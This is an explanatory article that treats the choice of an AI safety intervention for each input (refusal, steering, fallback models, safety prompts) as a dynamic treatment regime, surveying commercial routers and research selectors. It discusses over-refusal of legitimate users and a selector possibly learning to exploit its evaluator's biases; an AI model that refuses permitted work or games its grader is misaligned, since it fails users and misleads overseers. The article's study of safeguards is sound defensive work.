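# Choosing a Safety Intervention for Each Input as a Sequential Decision Problem

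## What does it mean to choose an intervention for each input?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to messages from people or other programs. Companies that sell access to these models train them to decline some requests and to take care with others. This training leaves gaps, so the companies add measures that act while the model is running. An intervention here is an action on one input that changes how the model behaves: refusing, adding a cautionary instruction, altering the model's internal computations, or sending the message to a different model. The available interventions, including doing nothing, make up a menu. A selector is the rule or trained component that picks from the menu. Engineers usually call it a router when it chooses between models.

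No single intervention suits every input. Refusal is the right response to someone who wants to make a nerve agent, but it is useless to a nurse who wants to know how nerve agents stop a patient's breathing. The selector therefore has to choose without being certain which intervention suits the input, and often has to choose again at every turn of a conversation. Medical statisticians have worked on a problem with the same structure, which they call dynamic treatment regimes, for about forty years. Nobody appears to have published a trial or an analysis that treats safety interventions as dynamic treatment regimes, so applying the idea to language models is still a proposal, though it borrows methods that have long been used elsewhere.

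### The menu

The option with the least overhead is to do nothing and let the model answer normally, which is the right choice for most traffic. When it is the wrong choice, the user gets a harmful answer that draws on the model's full ability, so the mistake becomes more harmful as models become more capable.

A safety instruction is text that the operator adds to what the model reads. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes something similar, called "safety summaries". These are short factual notes in which a separate model records earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can take them into account when it answers a later message that looks innocent. In internal tests on deliberately hard cases, the update improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, on what was then ChatGPT's default model.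 In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes, so by the company's own measurements the notes did little harm there. The model may still give an instruction too little weight, or lecture somebody who needed a plain answer. The notes can also contain errors, and graders gave them 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

Activation steering works further inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that goes along with some behavior, such as refusing, and add a vector along that direction while the model runs. They have to choose the vector's strength. If it is too weak, nothing changes, and if it is too strong, the model may refuse harmless requests or write badly about everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6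 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations for signs that it is about to give a harmful answer. Those classifiers read the activations without changing them, so they are part of the selector and not the menu of interventions.

A fallback sends the request to a second model that is less capable or stricter, on the assumption that this model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal or will handle the topic more carefully. An unnecessary fallback gives the user a poorer answer, makes them wait longer, and sometimes costs them money. A fallback can also be too mild, because the second model may still give the harmful answer.

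Refusal removes the direct harm and all of the help. Its characteristic mistake is over-refusal, refusing a harmless request or watering down the answer to it. Some of the clearest figures on how much help this removes come from security work. A "proof-of-concept exploit" is a small program showing that a software flaw can be attacked, and defenders write them to decide which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% for vetted defenders in an access program named Daybreak Blue. The requests are of the same kind in both cases, and almost all of the difference in usefulness comes from what the company knows about the person asking.

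How much harm a mistake does also depends on where it happens. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding agent, the user may get a chance to review the flagged action, so a false alarm may take only a click to resolve. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the task stops, so the same false alarm can end a long automated job.

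### The decision problem

X denotes all the information available to the selector when it chooses an intervention, which includes more than the latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the automated checks on its Claude models also cover stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a model switch. Anthropic says it also considers "trust signals" about the account.

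Write A for the intervention, one item from the menu. For every item *a* there is a potential outcome Y(a), the result that would follow if the selector applied *a* to this input. With five items on the menu, a single message has five potential outcomes, Y(pass through), Y(instruction), Y(steering), Y(fallback) and Y(refusal), and only one of them comes about. A selector is then a function d that takes X and returns an item from the menu. Its value is the average outcome if it handled all the traffic:

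V(d) = E[Y(d(X))]

Here E stands for the average over inputs, and over the randomness in the model's answers, since the same model can answer the same message well once and badly the next time. The best possible selector picks, for each x, the item with the highest expected outcome among inputs of that kind:

d*(x) = the *a* that maximizes E[Y(a) | X = x]

The natural baseline is the best fixed intervention, the one with the highest average E[Y(a)] when the operator applies it to every input. A fixed intervention is a selector that ignores X, so d* can never do worse than the best fixed one. But if the same intervention is best for nearly every kind of input, choosing per input adds little or nothing, and a real selector may do worse than the best fixed intervention because it makes errors that d* by definition does not.

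Language models are far easier to study than patients in one respect. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never learns what another drug would have done in the same week, but an engineer can run a stored message under all five interventions and have a judge (a person or another model) score the five answers. The engineer can therefore observe every Y(a) directly for a single turn. This method doesn't work when the outcome depends on what the user does afterwards, because nobody can rerun the same user with a different answer.

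### Safety and helpfulness in one outcome

Everything above assumes that Y is a single number worth maximizing. Choosing an intervention for each input is useful only when Y includes both safety and helpfulness. If Y measured safety alone, the best selector would refuse every input. If it measured only helpfulness, passing an input through would rarely be worse than intervening.

One way is to set a price. Let U(a) be how helpful the response is under intervention *a* and D(a) the harm it does, and define

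Y(a) = U(a) − λ · D(a)

where λ says how many units of helpfulness one unit of harm is worth. The other way is a hard limit: maximize average helpfulness, subject to average harm staying below some ceiling ε. The two are closer than they look. For a large stream of traffic, and if the selector may randomize in borderline cases, each ceiling corresponds to some price, so an operator who refuses to name a λ has usually chosen one anyway. A limit on every single input is a different thing. Under an average limit, a selector can spend its allowance of harm where that buys the most help. Under a limit for each input it cannot, and will turn away more people.

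Anthropic came close to the strict version when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

Sometimes a new system is better on both counts, and then λ does not matter. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in this way on difficult requests in general. OpenAI also published results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested both models on biology requests with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 99% for Sol. Whether Astra is an improvement in biology therefore depends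 on λ.

Suppose that one biology request in a thousand is harmful. This rate is invented, and SecureBio's test prompts are not a sample of real traffic. Out of a million requests, switching from Sol to Astra would stop 167 more harmful ones and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. The switch is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through does at least 221 times as much damage as a needless refusal. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the break-even ratio would fall to about 22. Most people would accept either ratio for help with a biological weapon, but few would for bad language. Because the same pair of percentages can be a clear gain in one domain and a clear loss in another, there is reason to be wary of any single "safety score" for a selector.

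### The medical model

Medical research long took as its model acute care, in which a patient falls ill, gets a treatment, and recovers or does not. Chronic illness does not fit this model, because someone with depression or an addiction may need treatment for years, and a doctor changes it as the patient improves, relapses or develops side effects. In such cases, researchers want to evaluate the whole plan for adjusting treatment. A dynamic treatment regime expresses such a plan as a sequence of decision rules, one per stage. Each rule takes the patient's history so far and returns a treatment, so two patients can follow the same regime and receive different treatments. For example, "Start with the drug; if symptoms have not halved after eight weeks, add psychotherapy; otherwise continue" is a regime with two stages.

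Much of the theory goes back to the epidemiologist James Robins, who was studying long-term workplace exposures in 1986. Workers who fall ill tend to leave the job, so the people with the longest exposure can look misleadingly healthy. Robins worked out how to estimate the effect of a long-term exposure when health and exposure affect each other over time. In 2003 the statistician Susan Murphy published a method for estimating the best regime from patient data. Computer scientists had meanwhile separately developed much the same concept, which they call a policy.

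| In medicine | With a language model | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Conversation | A user asks about medicines over several messages |
| Treatment | Intervention | The selector sends one message to a stricter model |
| Response | Judged result | A judge scores the answer for safety and helpfulness |
| Stage | Turn | The user writes again and the selector chooses again |

The correspondence is close enough that the definitions and most of the mathematics carry over, including the mathematics for problems with several stages, where a choice now changes what is best later. It is weakest in the first row, because some users word their messages to get a particular intervention, while patients don't usually make up symptoms to get a particular drug.

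### Selectors already in use

Large companies have been choosing interventions message by message since at least 2025. On September 2 of that year, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a "reasoning" model, whatever model the user had picked. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and these slower models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

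By the end of the month the router was running as a test. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing happened separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Many users, especially paying ones, were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that they had no way to turn the routing off, and The Decoder reported that they got no notice when it happened. These complaints should count when weighing the harm of a switch, because some of that harm comes from being switched at all, whatever the quality of the answer.

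In October, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) stated that sensitive conversations that began on a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would now go to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, so that help came sooner. The signs of distress that triggered the router were presumably the same as before, but OpenAI's view of which treatment worked better for the people showing them had changed.

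OpenAI has tried several ways of handling requests on dangerous technical subjects. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), in the spring of 2026 Codex sent suspicious security requests to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at hacking, and could send all of an account's requests there after repeated flags. With GPT-5.6, in June, OpenAI let users choose between waiting for an additional check on a flagged request and retrying it on a faster, less capable model. The company promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user.

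GPT-6 Astra has two tiers of monitoring in biology and security. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches either subject. If it does, a second model, trained for safety reasoning, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. In some higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also pause an answer midway while a separate check runs, after which the answer either resumes or stops. OpenAI also trained the model to have a more conservative refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk. The model then refuses many requests with both good and bad uses that it would allow under the standard boundary. This description of the two tiers is for GPT-6 Astra, not its successor GPT-6.2, which was released in November with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). For programs that call OpenAI's security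 models through the API, the company's *Cybersecurity checks* describes errors and a temporary loss of access, but doesn't mention switching to a weaker model.

Anthropic relies on fallback much more. Smaller AI systems called classifiers examine each request to Fable 5, and when one flags a request, Claude runs it again on a model from the less capable Opus series. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites an Anthropic figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. This visibility became a point of dispute in June 2026.

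In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. After consulting experts, it rewrote the "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from permitted content, to spell out benign uses in detail. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks (requests diverted to the weaker model) fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly stay with Fable. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and so does a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably harmless.

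The 85% figure counts fallbacks, and a fallback is not necessarily an error. Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for harmful requests that the old boundary caught and the new one lets through. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content ("dual-use" means having both beneficial and dangerous applications). The update very likely helped many students and doctors, but the public figures don't show how much it reduced safety, if at all.

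In most Claude applications, flagged security queries to the current model, Fable 5.2, go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. API customers have to configure the fallback themselves. For the mid-range model Opus 5.5, security requests fall back to Opus 4.8, while dual-use biology and certain work on building advanced language models fall back to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

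The two companies also differ in how long a choice lasts. OpenAI's 2025 router made a new choice for each message. After a switch in Claude, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so one mistaken flag can affect many turns. Even if the user does change it back, the original request may still be in the conversation and trigger the classifier again, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

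### Acting on risk and acting on effect

All of these selectors, as their makers describe them, work from an estimate of risk, such as whether a message shows distress, a request falls under virology, or an account has collected too many flags. They intervene if the answer is yes or the score is high enough. A treatment regime instead chooses based on how much better the result would be with the intervention than without it for that kind of input.

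In symbols, the risk of an input is the harm to expect if it passes through, r(x) = E[D(pass through) | X = x]. The effect of an intervention *a* is

τ(x) = E[Y(a) − Y(pass through) | X = x]

Choosing inputs by their risk is sometimes equivalent to choosing them by the intervention's effect. Suppose an intervention removes the same fraction ρ of the expected harm from every input and reduces helpfulness by the same amount c each time. Then τ(x) = λ·ρ·r(x) − c. The effect increases with the risk, so the best rule is to intervene whenever r(x) exceeds the fixed threshold c/(λρ). Doctors use similar reasoning when they prescribe cholesterol drugs to the patients with the highest risk of a heart attack. If the drug cuts everyone's risk by about the same proportion, those patients benefit most.

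We have little reason to expect ρ or c to be constant for safety interventions. The table below gives invented numbers for four messages, each of which can either pass through or go to a stricter model. The stricter model is good with people in distress but has no special defenses against technical tricks. Each pair gives helpfulness and then the probability of harm, and λ is 2.

| Message | Pass through | Stricter model | Gain from switching |
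|---|---|---|---|
| Request for malware, in a disguise that works on both models | 0.0 / 0.60 | 0.0 / 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Question about doses, after earlier signs of distress | 0.5 / 0.30 | 0.6 / 0.05 | +0.60 |
| Request from an unknown account to finish a half-built exploit | 0.5 / 0.30 | 0.5 / 0.28 | +0.04 |
| Nurse's question about how a toxin works | 0.9 / 0.02 | 0.6 / 0.01 | −0.28 |

The malware request is by far the riskiest, but switching it to the stricter model gains almost nothing. The question about doses is half as risky, and switching it gains six times as much. If the stricter model is slow or expensive and can be used for only one message in four, a selector that ranks by risk will use it for the malware request.

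More room would not solve the problem, because the second and third messages have the same risk, 0.30. Any rule that uses only the risk score, even one with several thresholds, must treat them alike. Suppose refusal is also an option. For the exploit, refusal scores 0, slightly better than the stricter model's −0.06. For the person asking about doses, suppose that being turned away leaves a 0.10 chance of harm. Refusal then scores −0.20, while the stricter model scores 0.50. The two messages therefore need different interventions, which a rule based only on risk cannot give them.

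The companies do consider the effects of their interventions. OpenAI changed which model receives requests from people in distress because it thought another model would serve them better. Anthropic chooses the destination model by subject, and Opus 5 has no biology fallback of its own because the company judges it less capable than Fable 5 of the biology work that worries the company. But in the published accounts, people do this reasoning in advance, for a whole category of requests at a time. None of the accounts describes a selector that estimates what a switch or a block would change for an individual request.

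There are good reasons to choose interventions by risk instead of by estimated effect. A risk classifier can be trained on messages that experts label without running any intervention. Estimating an effect requires results from at least two interventions on comparable inputs, and a product that always sends flagged virology questions to the weaker model collects results for only one. A risk rule is also easier to explain to a user or a regulator. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, an operator may reasonably prefer to block the whole category rather than rely on a finer estimate that could be wrong in the rare cases that matter. That argument is strong for biological weapons but much weaker for a person in distress, because refusing and answering carelessly can both do harm.

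## How do existing research systems make the choice?

Like commercial selectors, most research selectors check for a sign of danger and intervene when they find one. Researchers publish far more detail than companies do, though. Some of their systems also set the strength of an intervention, choose among several, or try one and choose again based on the result.

### Whether to intervene

Ordinary activation steering adds the same vector for every input. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, which then refused to name two countries that use the euro. Their conditional activation steering first tests the input and adds the vector only if it is needed. With this test, the model answered the question but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

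The method uses a behavior vector and a condition vector. To make the behavior vector, the researchers attached 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer to each of 100 ordinary instructions, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the model's activations over those openings and extracted one direction per layer with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. They made the condition vector in much the same way, but from whole prompts, contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories with ordinary instructions.

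While the model runs, the system changes its activations h to

h′ = h + f(m) · α · v

where v is the behavior vector, α is its strength, and m measures how closely the activations line up with the condition vector. The function f is a switch. It equals 1 if m falls on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and side, and keeps the one that best separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model that refused few harmful requests to begin with, the search produced the rule "steer if m at layer 7 is below 0.048".

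With that rule, Hermes 2 Pro's refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% of harmful test prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% of harmless ones. A Qwen model's refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% of harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% of harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained for safety, refused 76.2% of harmful prompts and 2.0% of harmless ones without any steering. These are large gains for a method that doesn't change the model's weights. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection of everyday instructions used to build the condition vector. It is also much easier to distinguish everyday instructions from requests to glorify suicide than to distinguish a nurse's question about nerve agents from a poisoner's.

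Lee and colleagues also combined several condition vectors into rules that could only turn refusal on or off, such as "if the input is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse". Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except a permitted subject, such as health questions. These reversed rules worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others, so it was easier to restrict a model to hate speech than to legal opinions.

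A condition on the prompt alone cannot respond to an answer that starts safely and then becomes unsafe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides again whether to intervene at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The system uses a value, V, which is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the unmodified model continues from the prompt and the text so far. It allows only tokens that keep V at or above a threshold c, between 0 and 1, and leaves the relative probabilities of those tokens unchanged.

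In practice, the system draws several candidate tokens from the model, estimates V for each one, and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate. A small neural network computes the estimates from the model's activations. The researchers trained this network on responses that another language model had labeled safe or unsafe.

Einbinder and colleagues count an intervention as unnecessary if the response would have been safe without it. If V is exact, they prove that

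P(V ever falls below c, given that the response is safe) ≤ c/(1 − c) × E[(1 − p)/p]

where p is the probability, before the first token, that the model will answer the prompt safely, and E averages over the prompts behind safe responses. Suppose p is 0.9 for every prompt. With c at 0.3, the filter would then interfere with at most 4.8% of safe responses, and with c at 0.5, at most 11%. If p is only 0.6, the limit at c = 0.3 rises to 29%, so the guarantee is weakest for the prompts on which the model is least reliable.

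The proof tracks the odds that the response will turn out unsafe, (1 − V)/V, divided by their starting value, (1 − p)/p. Among responses that end safely, this ratio is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, as this one does, has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. V falls below c only if the ratio rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so substituting that number for k gives the bound.

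A trained network only approximates V, so the proof does not cover the system in use. The researchers therefore use a separate collection of safe responses to set the threshold, with a statistical procedure called conformal risk control. The user chooses an acceptable rate of unnecessary intervention, and the procedure finds a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit for new prompts from the same source. In their tests, the actual rate stayed close to the requested one.

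With the filter, the share of responses judged harmless rose from 84% to 93.5% on the first set of test prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on the second and from 86% to 92.5% on the third. An earlier method, which shifts all the token probabilities toward safer tokens, reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. But the researchers had allowed the filter to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses in these runs, and a limit as high as 85% guarantees little. These limits overstate the damage, because a disturbance may be a single replaced word, and the filtered answers stayed closer to the original model's than those of the rival methods in the same paper's comparisons. The same Llama model labeled the training responses and judged the final ones, which probably inflates the safety figures somewhat.

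### How strongly to intervene

A switch treats a borderline input exactly like a flagrant one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a dial at every layer they steer. If t is the activation vector for one token and T(t) is what some existing steering method would turn it into, their system uses

(1 − g) · t + g · T(t)

where g, the gate, is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the token passes unchanged, and at 1 it gets the full treatment.

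Each layer's gate is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the activations belong to the unwanted kind of text. To train the gates against toxic language, the researchers needed 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence, because nobody had marked which words made it toxic, and then applied the trained gate to individual tokens. If a gate has learned nothing, its output stays near one half for every token, and the system falls back to ordinary, unselective steering.

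Stronger steering removes more toxicity but also damages the model, so a fair comparison must limit the damage from every method. The researchers set each method to the strength that removed the most toxicity without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering scores on a general knowledge test by more than 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxicity in the models' completions of provocative prompts.

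| Method | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Conditional activation steering | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Steering vector, same strength everywhere | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same vector with gates | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The gates helped on all three models and with the two other steering methods the researchers tried. Their advantage over a simple switch, conditional activation steering, is less certain. On the largest model, the two other methods left 12.8% and 13.8% toxicity even with gates, compared with 11.1% for the switch. On Gemma, however, the switch did worse than steering every input at one strength. A selector's performance evidently depends a good deal on the intervention it controls.

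An experiment that used bananas as a stand-in for offensive content shows why the gates allow stronger steering. Models under unselective steering drifted into computer code or an ancient Chinese text when asked to continue a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With gates, and at twice the overall strength, they continued with a story about an old man, and the steering still removed bananas from their continuation of a prompt about a monkey eating bananas.

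Strength can also vary over the course of an answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a system that uses an internal signal of refusal to decide whether to steer. If it steers, it adds one vector for refusing and another for offering a constructive alternative. The response emphasizes refusal at first and gradually shifts toward the alternative, so the person gets more than a refusal.

All these systems set the strength by formula, without first testing whether it works on the input. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a more direct method for a very small model. A classifier first determines whether the input concerns shutdown. If it does, and an intervention seems warranted, the system tries up to five strengths on that input and keeps the smallest one that changes the response as required and also satisfies a condition on the model's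 output probabilities. This takes extra computation, but the system can choose a strength based on its observed effect on that input.

### Which intervention to use

A message may be dangerous in more than one way, and steering against one danger can leave another unaddressed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, give the example of a request about suicide with a firearm. With two earlier steering methods, the model offered crisis support and then gave details about the lethality of gunshot wounds. Their system, CAM-Steer, keeps a separate safety direction for each of seven categories of harm, such as self-harm, violence and privacy, and combines them to suit the prompt.

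For every category, the researchers average the activations from safe examples and from unsafe examples. When a prompt arrives, CAM-Steer measures how much closer its activations are to the unsafe average than to the safe one, and converts the difference to a risk score between 0 and 1. It then sums the seven directions, weighting each by its score. It rotates the activations toward this combined direction rather than adding the direction to them, which keeps their overall size the same. The rotation happens once, at one layer and on the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer.

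Each category k has a maximum angle φₖ, set in advance. With wₖ for the category's risk score, the angle of rotation is

angle = (largest wₖ) × (Σ wₖφₖ / Σ wₖ)

Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 for privacy and 0.4 for financial crime, with maximum angles of 20 and 10 degrees (all four numbers are invented). The weighted average of the angles is 16.7 degrees, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a rotation of 13.3 degrees. A prompt that scores zero in every category passes unchanged.

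On Llama 3.1 8B, CAM-Steer raised the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely from 72.4% to 92.7%. The best competitor, a fixed steering vector, reached 87.1%, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless questions that sound dangerous, scoring 85% on a test of such questions against 96% for CAM-Steer. Conditional activation steering reached only 69.1% on harmful prompts, below the model with no steering, although it had worked well in its inventors' own tests. Weaker tuning may be part of the reason, since researchers rarely tune a competitor's system as carefully as their own.

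CAM-Steer's gains are smaller on prompts that combine several harms, the problem it was built for. It raised Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses on these prompts from 83.3% to 88.9%. SafeSteer, an older method that steers by category, reached 87.3%, but the researchers had given it the correct harm labels, which no real system would have.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of CAM-Steer one at a time, so we can estimate how much the choice of direction contributes. The losses below are percentage-point drops in the share of safe responses in the main test.

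| Change to CAM-Steer | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the highest-scoring category | −0.65 | −2.14 | −0.21 |
| Weight all categories equally | −1.86 | −2.64 | −1.31 |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | −4.79 | −4.57 | −1.00 |
| Add the vector instead of rotating | −6.36 | −9.16 | −1.64 |

Mixing the directions equally, whatever harms the prompt contains, lowers performance by less than three points on every model. Adjusting the strength to the prompt matters more on two of the three models, and how the vector is applied matters most on all three. One reason may be that the risk scores are only moderately accurate. Given one prompt that contains a certain harm and one that does not, the score for that harm is higher for the prompt that contains it 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the category. The seven directions may also all push the model toward much the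 same cautious behavior, so that it makes little difference which one the system picks. Other researchers choose the layer at which to steer for each input, instead of the direction.

The items on a menu can also be written rules. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety monitor for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The monitor needs the applicable rules to judge an agent's actions, because an action that is fine in a private workspace may need approval on a shared system. The monitor, a four-billion-parameter model also called RePolicy, takes as input the full record of an agent's actions and short descriptions of the policies in a library. It retrieves the text of up to five policies that seem relevant, then gives its reasons and a verdict of safe or unsafe.

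The researchers trained RePolicy in two stages. First, it learned to imitate worked examples taken from more than 20,000 synthetic records, each with an applicable policy and a correct verdict. Then, in reinforcement learning, it made several attempts at each record and received a numerical reward for formatting its answer correctly, requesting the right policy and reaching the right verdict. Training favored the attempts that scored higher than others on the same record. To stop the model from memorizing the policy library, the researchers kept shuffling and renaming the policies and mixed in fake ones.

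During the second stage, the rate at which RePolicy found the right policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%, while the average number of policies it requested rose from about 1.9 to 3.2. A request counts as correct if it includes the right policy, so some of the improvement may come from requesting more policies. But RePolicy picked the fake policies less than 1% of the time.

On six collections of agent records, RePolicy reached an average F1 score of 88.15. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of unsafe records that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 19 other systems, scored 84.17. Most of RePolicy's improvement came from imitation, which raised the underlying model's score from 58.47 to 86.95. When the researchers repeated the training without policy selection, the final score was 85.83, so learning to choose the policy added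 a modest 2.3 points or so. RePolicy only judges records of what agents have already done, and nobody has yet tested whether choosing the right policy would make an agent behave better.

### Choosing again after seeing the result

*SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) comes closest to a treatment regime. An evaluator scores each answer the model gives, and the system stops if the score reaches 0.9 or no attempts remain. Otherwise, the system picks one of eleven strategies for rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and the model answers the same message again.

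All eleven strategies are variations on one item on the menu, the safety instruction. They differ in how much information about earlier attempts the rewriting model receives. "Minimal" gives it no history beyond the latest feedback, while "raw history" gives it every earlier prompt, response and score. Others give it a summary, or the best, worst and most recent attempts, or a comparison of the best with the worst. Refusal is not a separate option, though a rewritten prompt can lead the model to refuse. The system does not intervene if the first answer passes.

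The selector takes 36 numbers as input. Only seven describe the current message: an estimate of its difficulty, two measures of its wording, and four numbers that serve as a rough fingerprint for recognizing similar messages. Six more describe the category of harm, including its risk level and the average length of prompts in that category. The other 23 record progress so far, such as the average of recent scores, whether they are rising or falling, how well the best strategy has done, and how many attempts the system has used. A few of these track how far the training run has advanced, so they would mean little outside training. None of the 36 represents the text of the model's last answer, so the selector receives a low score for a bad attempt but little information about what was wrong with it.

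The evaluator, which uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives each response a quality score q and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = q⁶ · s⁴

unless any of the critical safety measures, such as the one for violent content, falls below a limit of about 0.8, in which case the reward is zero. This combines the price on harm from the previous section with a hard limit on every response. Above the limit, quality counts for more than safety. The high powers make the reward very steep, so a response with 0.9 on both scores earns only 0.35. The researchers trained the selector with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to predict the long-run reward of each available action. Another group has used the same technique to train a guardrail based on control theory.

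The researchers tested SafeCtrl-RL on 600 prompts, 50 from each of twelve categories of harm, and on four models with between 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters. The makers of some of these models had deliberately left them without safety training. The researchers also tested each of the eleven strategies by using it at every attempt in the same loop. The figures are average rewards.

| Model | No safeguard | Raw history | Best single strategy for this model | SafeCtrl-RL |
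|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSheep | 0.193 | 0.935 | 0.935 (raw history, hybrid) | 0.833 |
| DialoGPT | 0.287 | 0.567 | 0.589 (minimal) | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.290 | 0.781 | 0.879 (progressive summary) | 0.898 |
| Evil-Alpaca | 0.451 | 0.945 | 0.945 (raw history, AI summary) | 0.894 |
| Average | 0.305 | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.818 |

Orme and colleagues emphasize that SafeCtrl-RL has the highest average of any method they tested, 0.818. Almost all of its improvement over the unprotected models comes from the loop of scoring and retrying, which every strategy shares. Choosing among the strategies added 0.011 to the 0.807 average of raw history, the best single strategy overall.

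Even that comparison is biased in the selector's favor, because an operator normally knows which model it is running and could try all eleven strategies on it and keep the best one. Taking the best strategy for each model from the table gives an average of (0.935 + 0.589 + 0.879 + 0.945) / 4 = 0.837, which is higher than SafeCtrl-RL's. The selector scores higher than the best fixed strategy on two models and lower on the other two, and its largest loss, 0.102 on BlackSheep, is bigger than its largest gain.

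The figure of 0.837 is somewhat too high, because the winning strategies were picked using the same results that were then averaged, and the highest of eleven noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. An operator who chose a strategy on one set of prompts and used it on another would probably do slightly worse. But SafeCtrl-RL's lead of 0.011 is also uncertain, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. In a second experiment, which used a smaller sample of prompts and recorded the best attempt for each, the system's average score was nearly the same, but its scores on the four models differed from those in the table by between 0.07 and 0.11, far more than the lead. The results are compatible with a selector that has learned roughly which strategy suits which model and gains nothing from varying the strategy by input.

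There is better evidence that the selector saves attempts. SafeCtrl-RL needed about 3.7 attempts per prompt, while most fixed strategies needed between 4.5 and 5.2. In a small timing test, it took 89 seconds per response, compared with 80 for the minimal strategy and 129 for the slowest one measured. Most of that time went to the evaluator, which took about 20 seconds per call. These response times are too long for a chat service.

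The evaluator is also the main reason to be cautious about the scores. Gemini supplied the reward during training, decided when to stop, and graded the final answers. If it has a weakness, such as a bias toward a certain tone, the selector could have learned to exploit it, and the final score would count the result as success. The fixed strategies benefit from the same stopping rule, but they were not trained on the evaluator's scores. Orme and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the advantage would survive a change of evaluator. They also have not tested large models with thorough safety training, which need help with different prompts than the ones an uncensored three-billion-parameter model fails on.

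SafeCtrl-RL makes a sequence of choices within a single turn. The user sends one message and waits while the system makes repeated attempts at an answer, discarding each failed attempt before the next. The researchers leave multi-turn conversations, in which the user reacts to each answer, for future work.

### Detecting a condition or comparing alternatives

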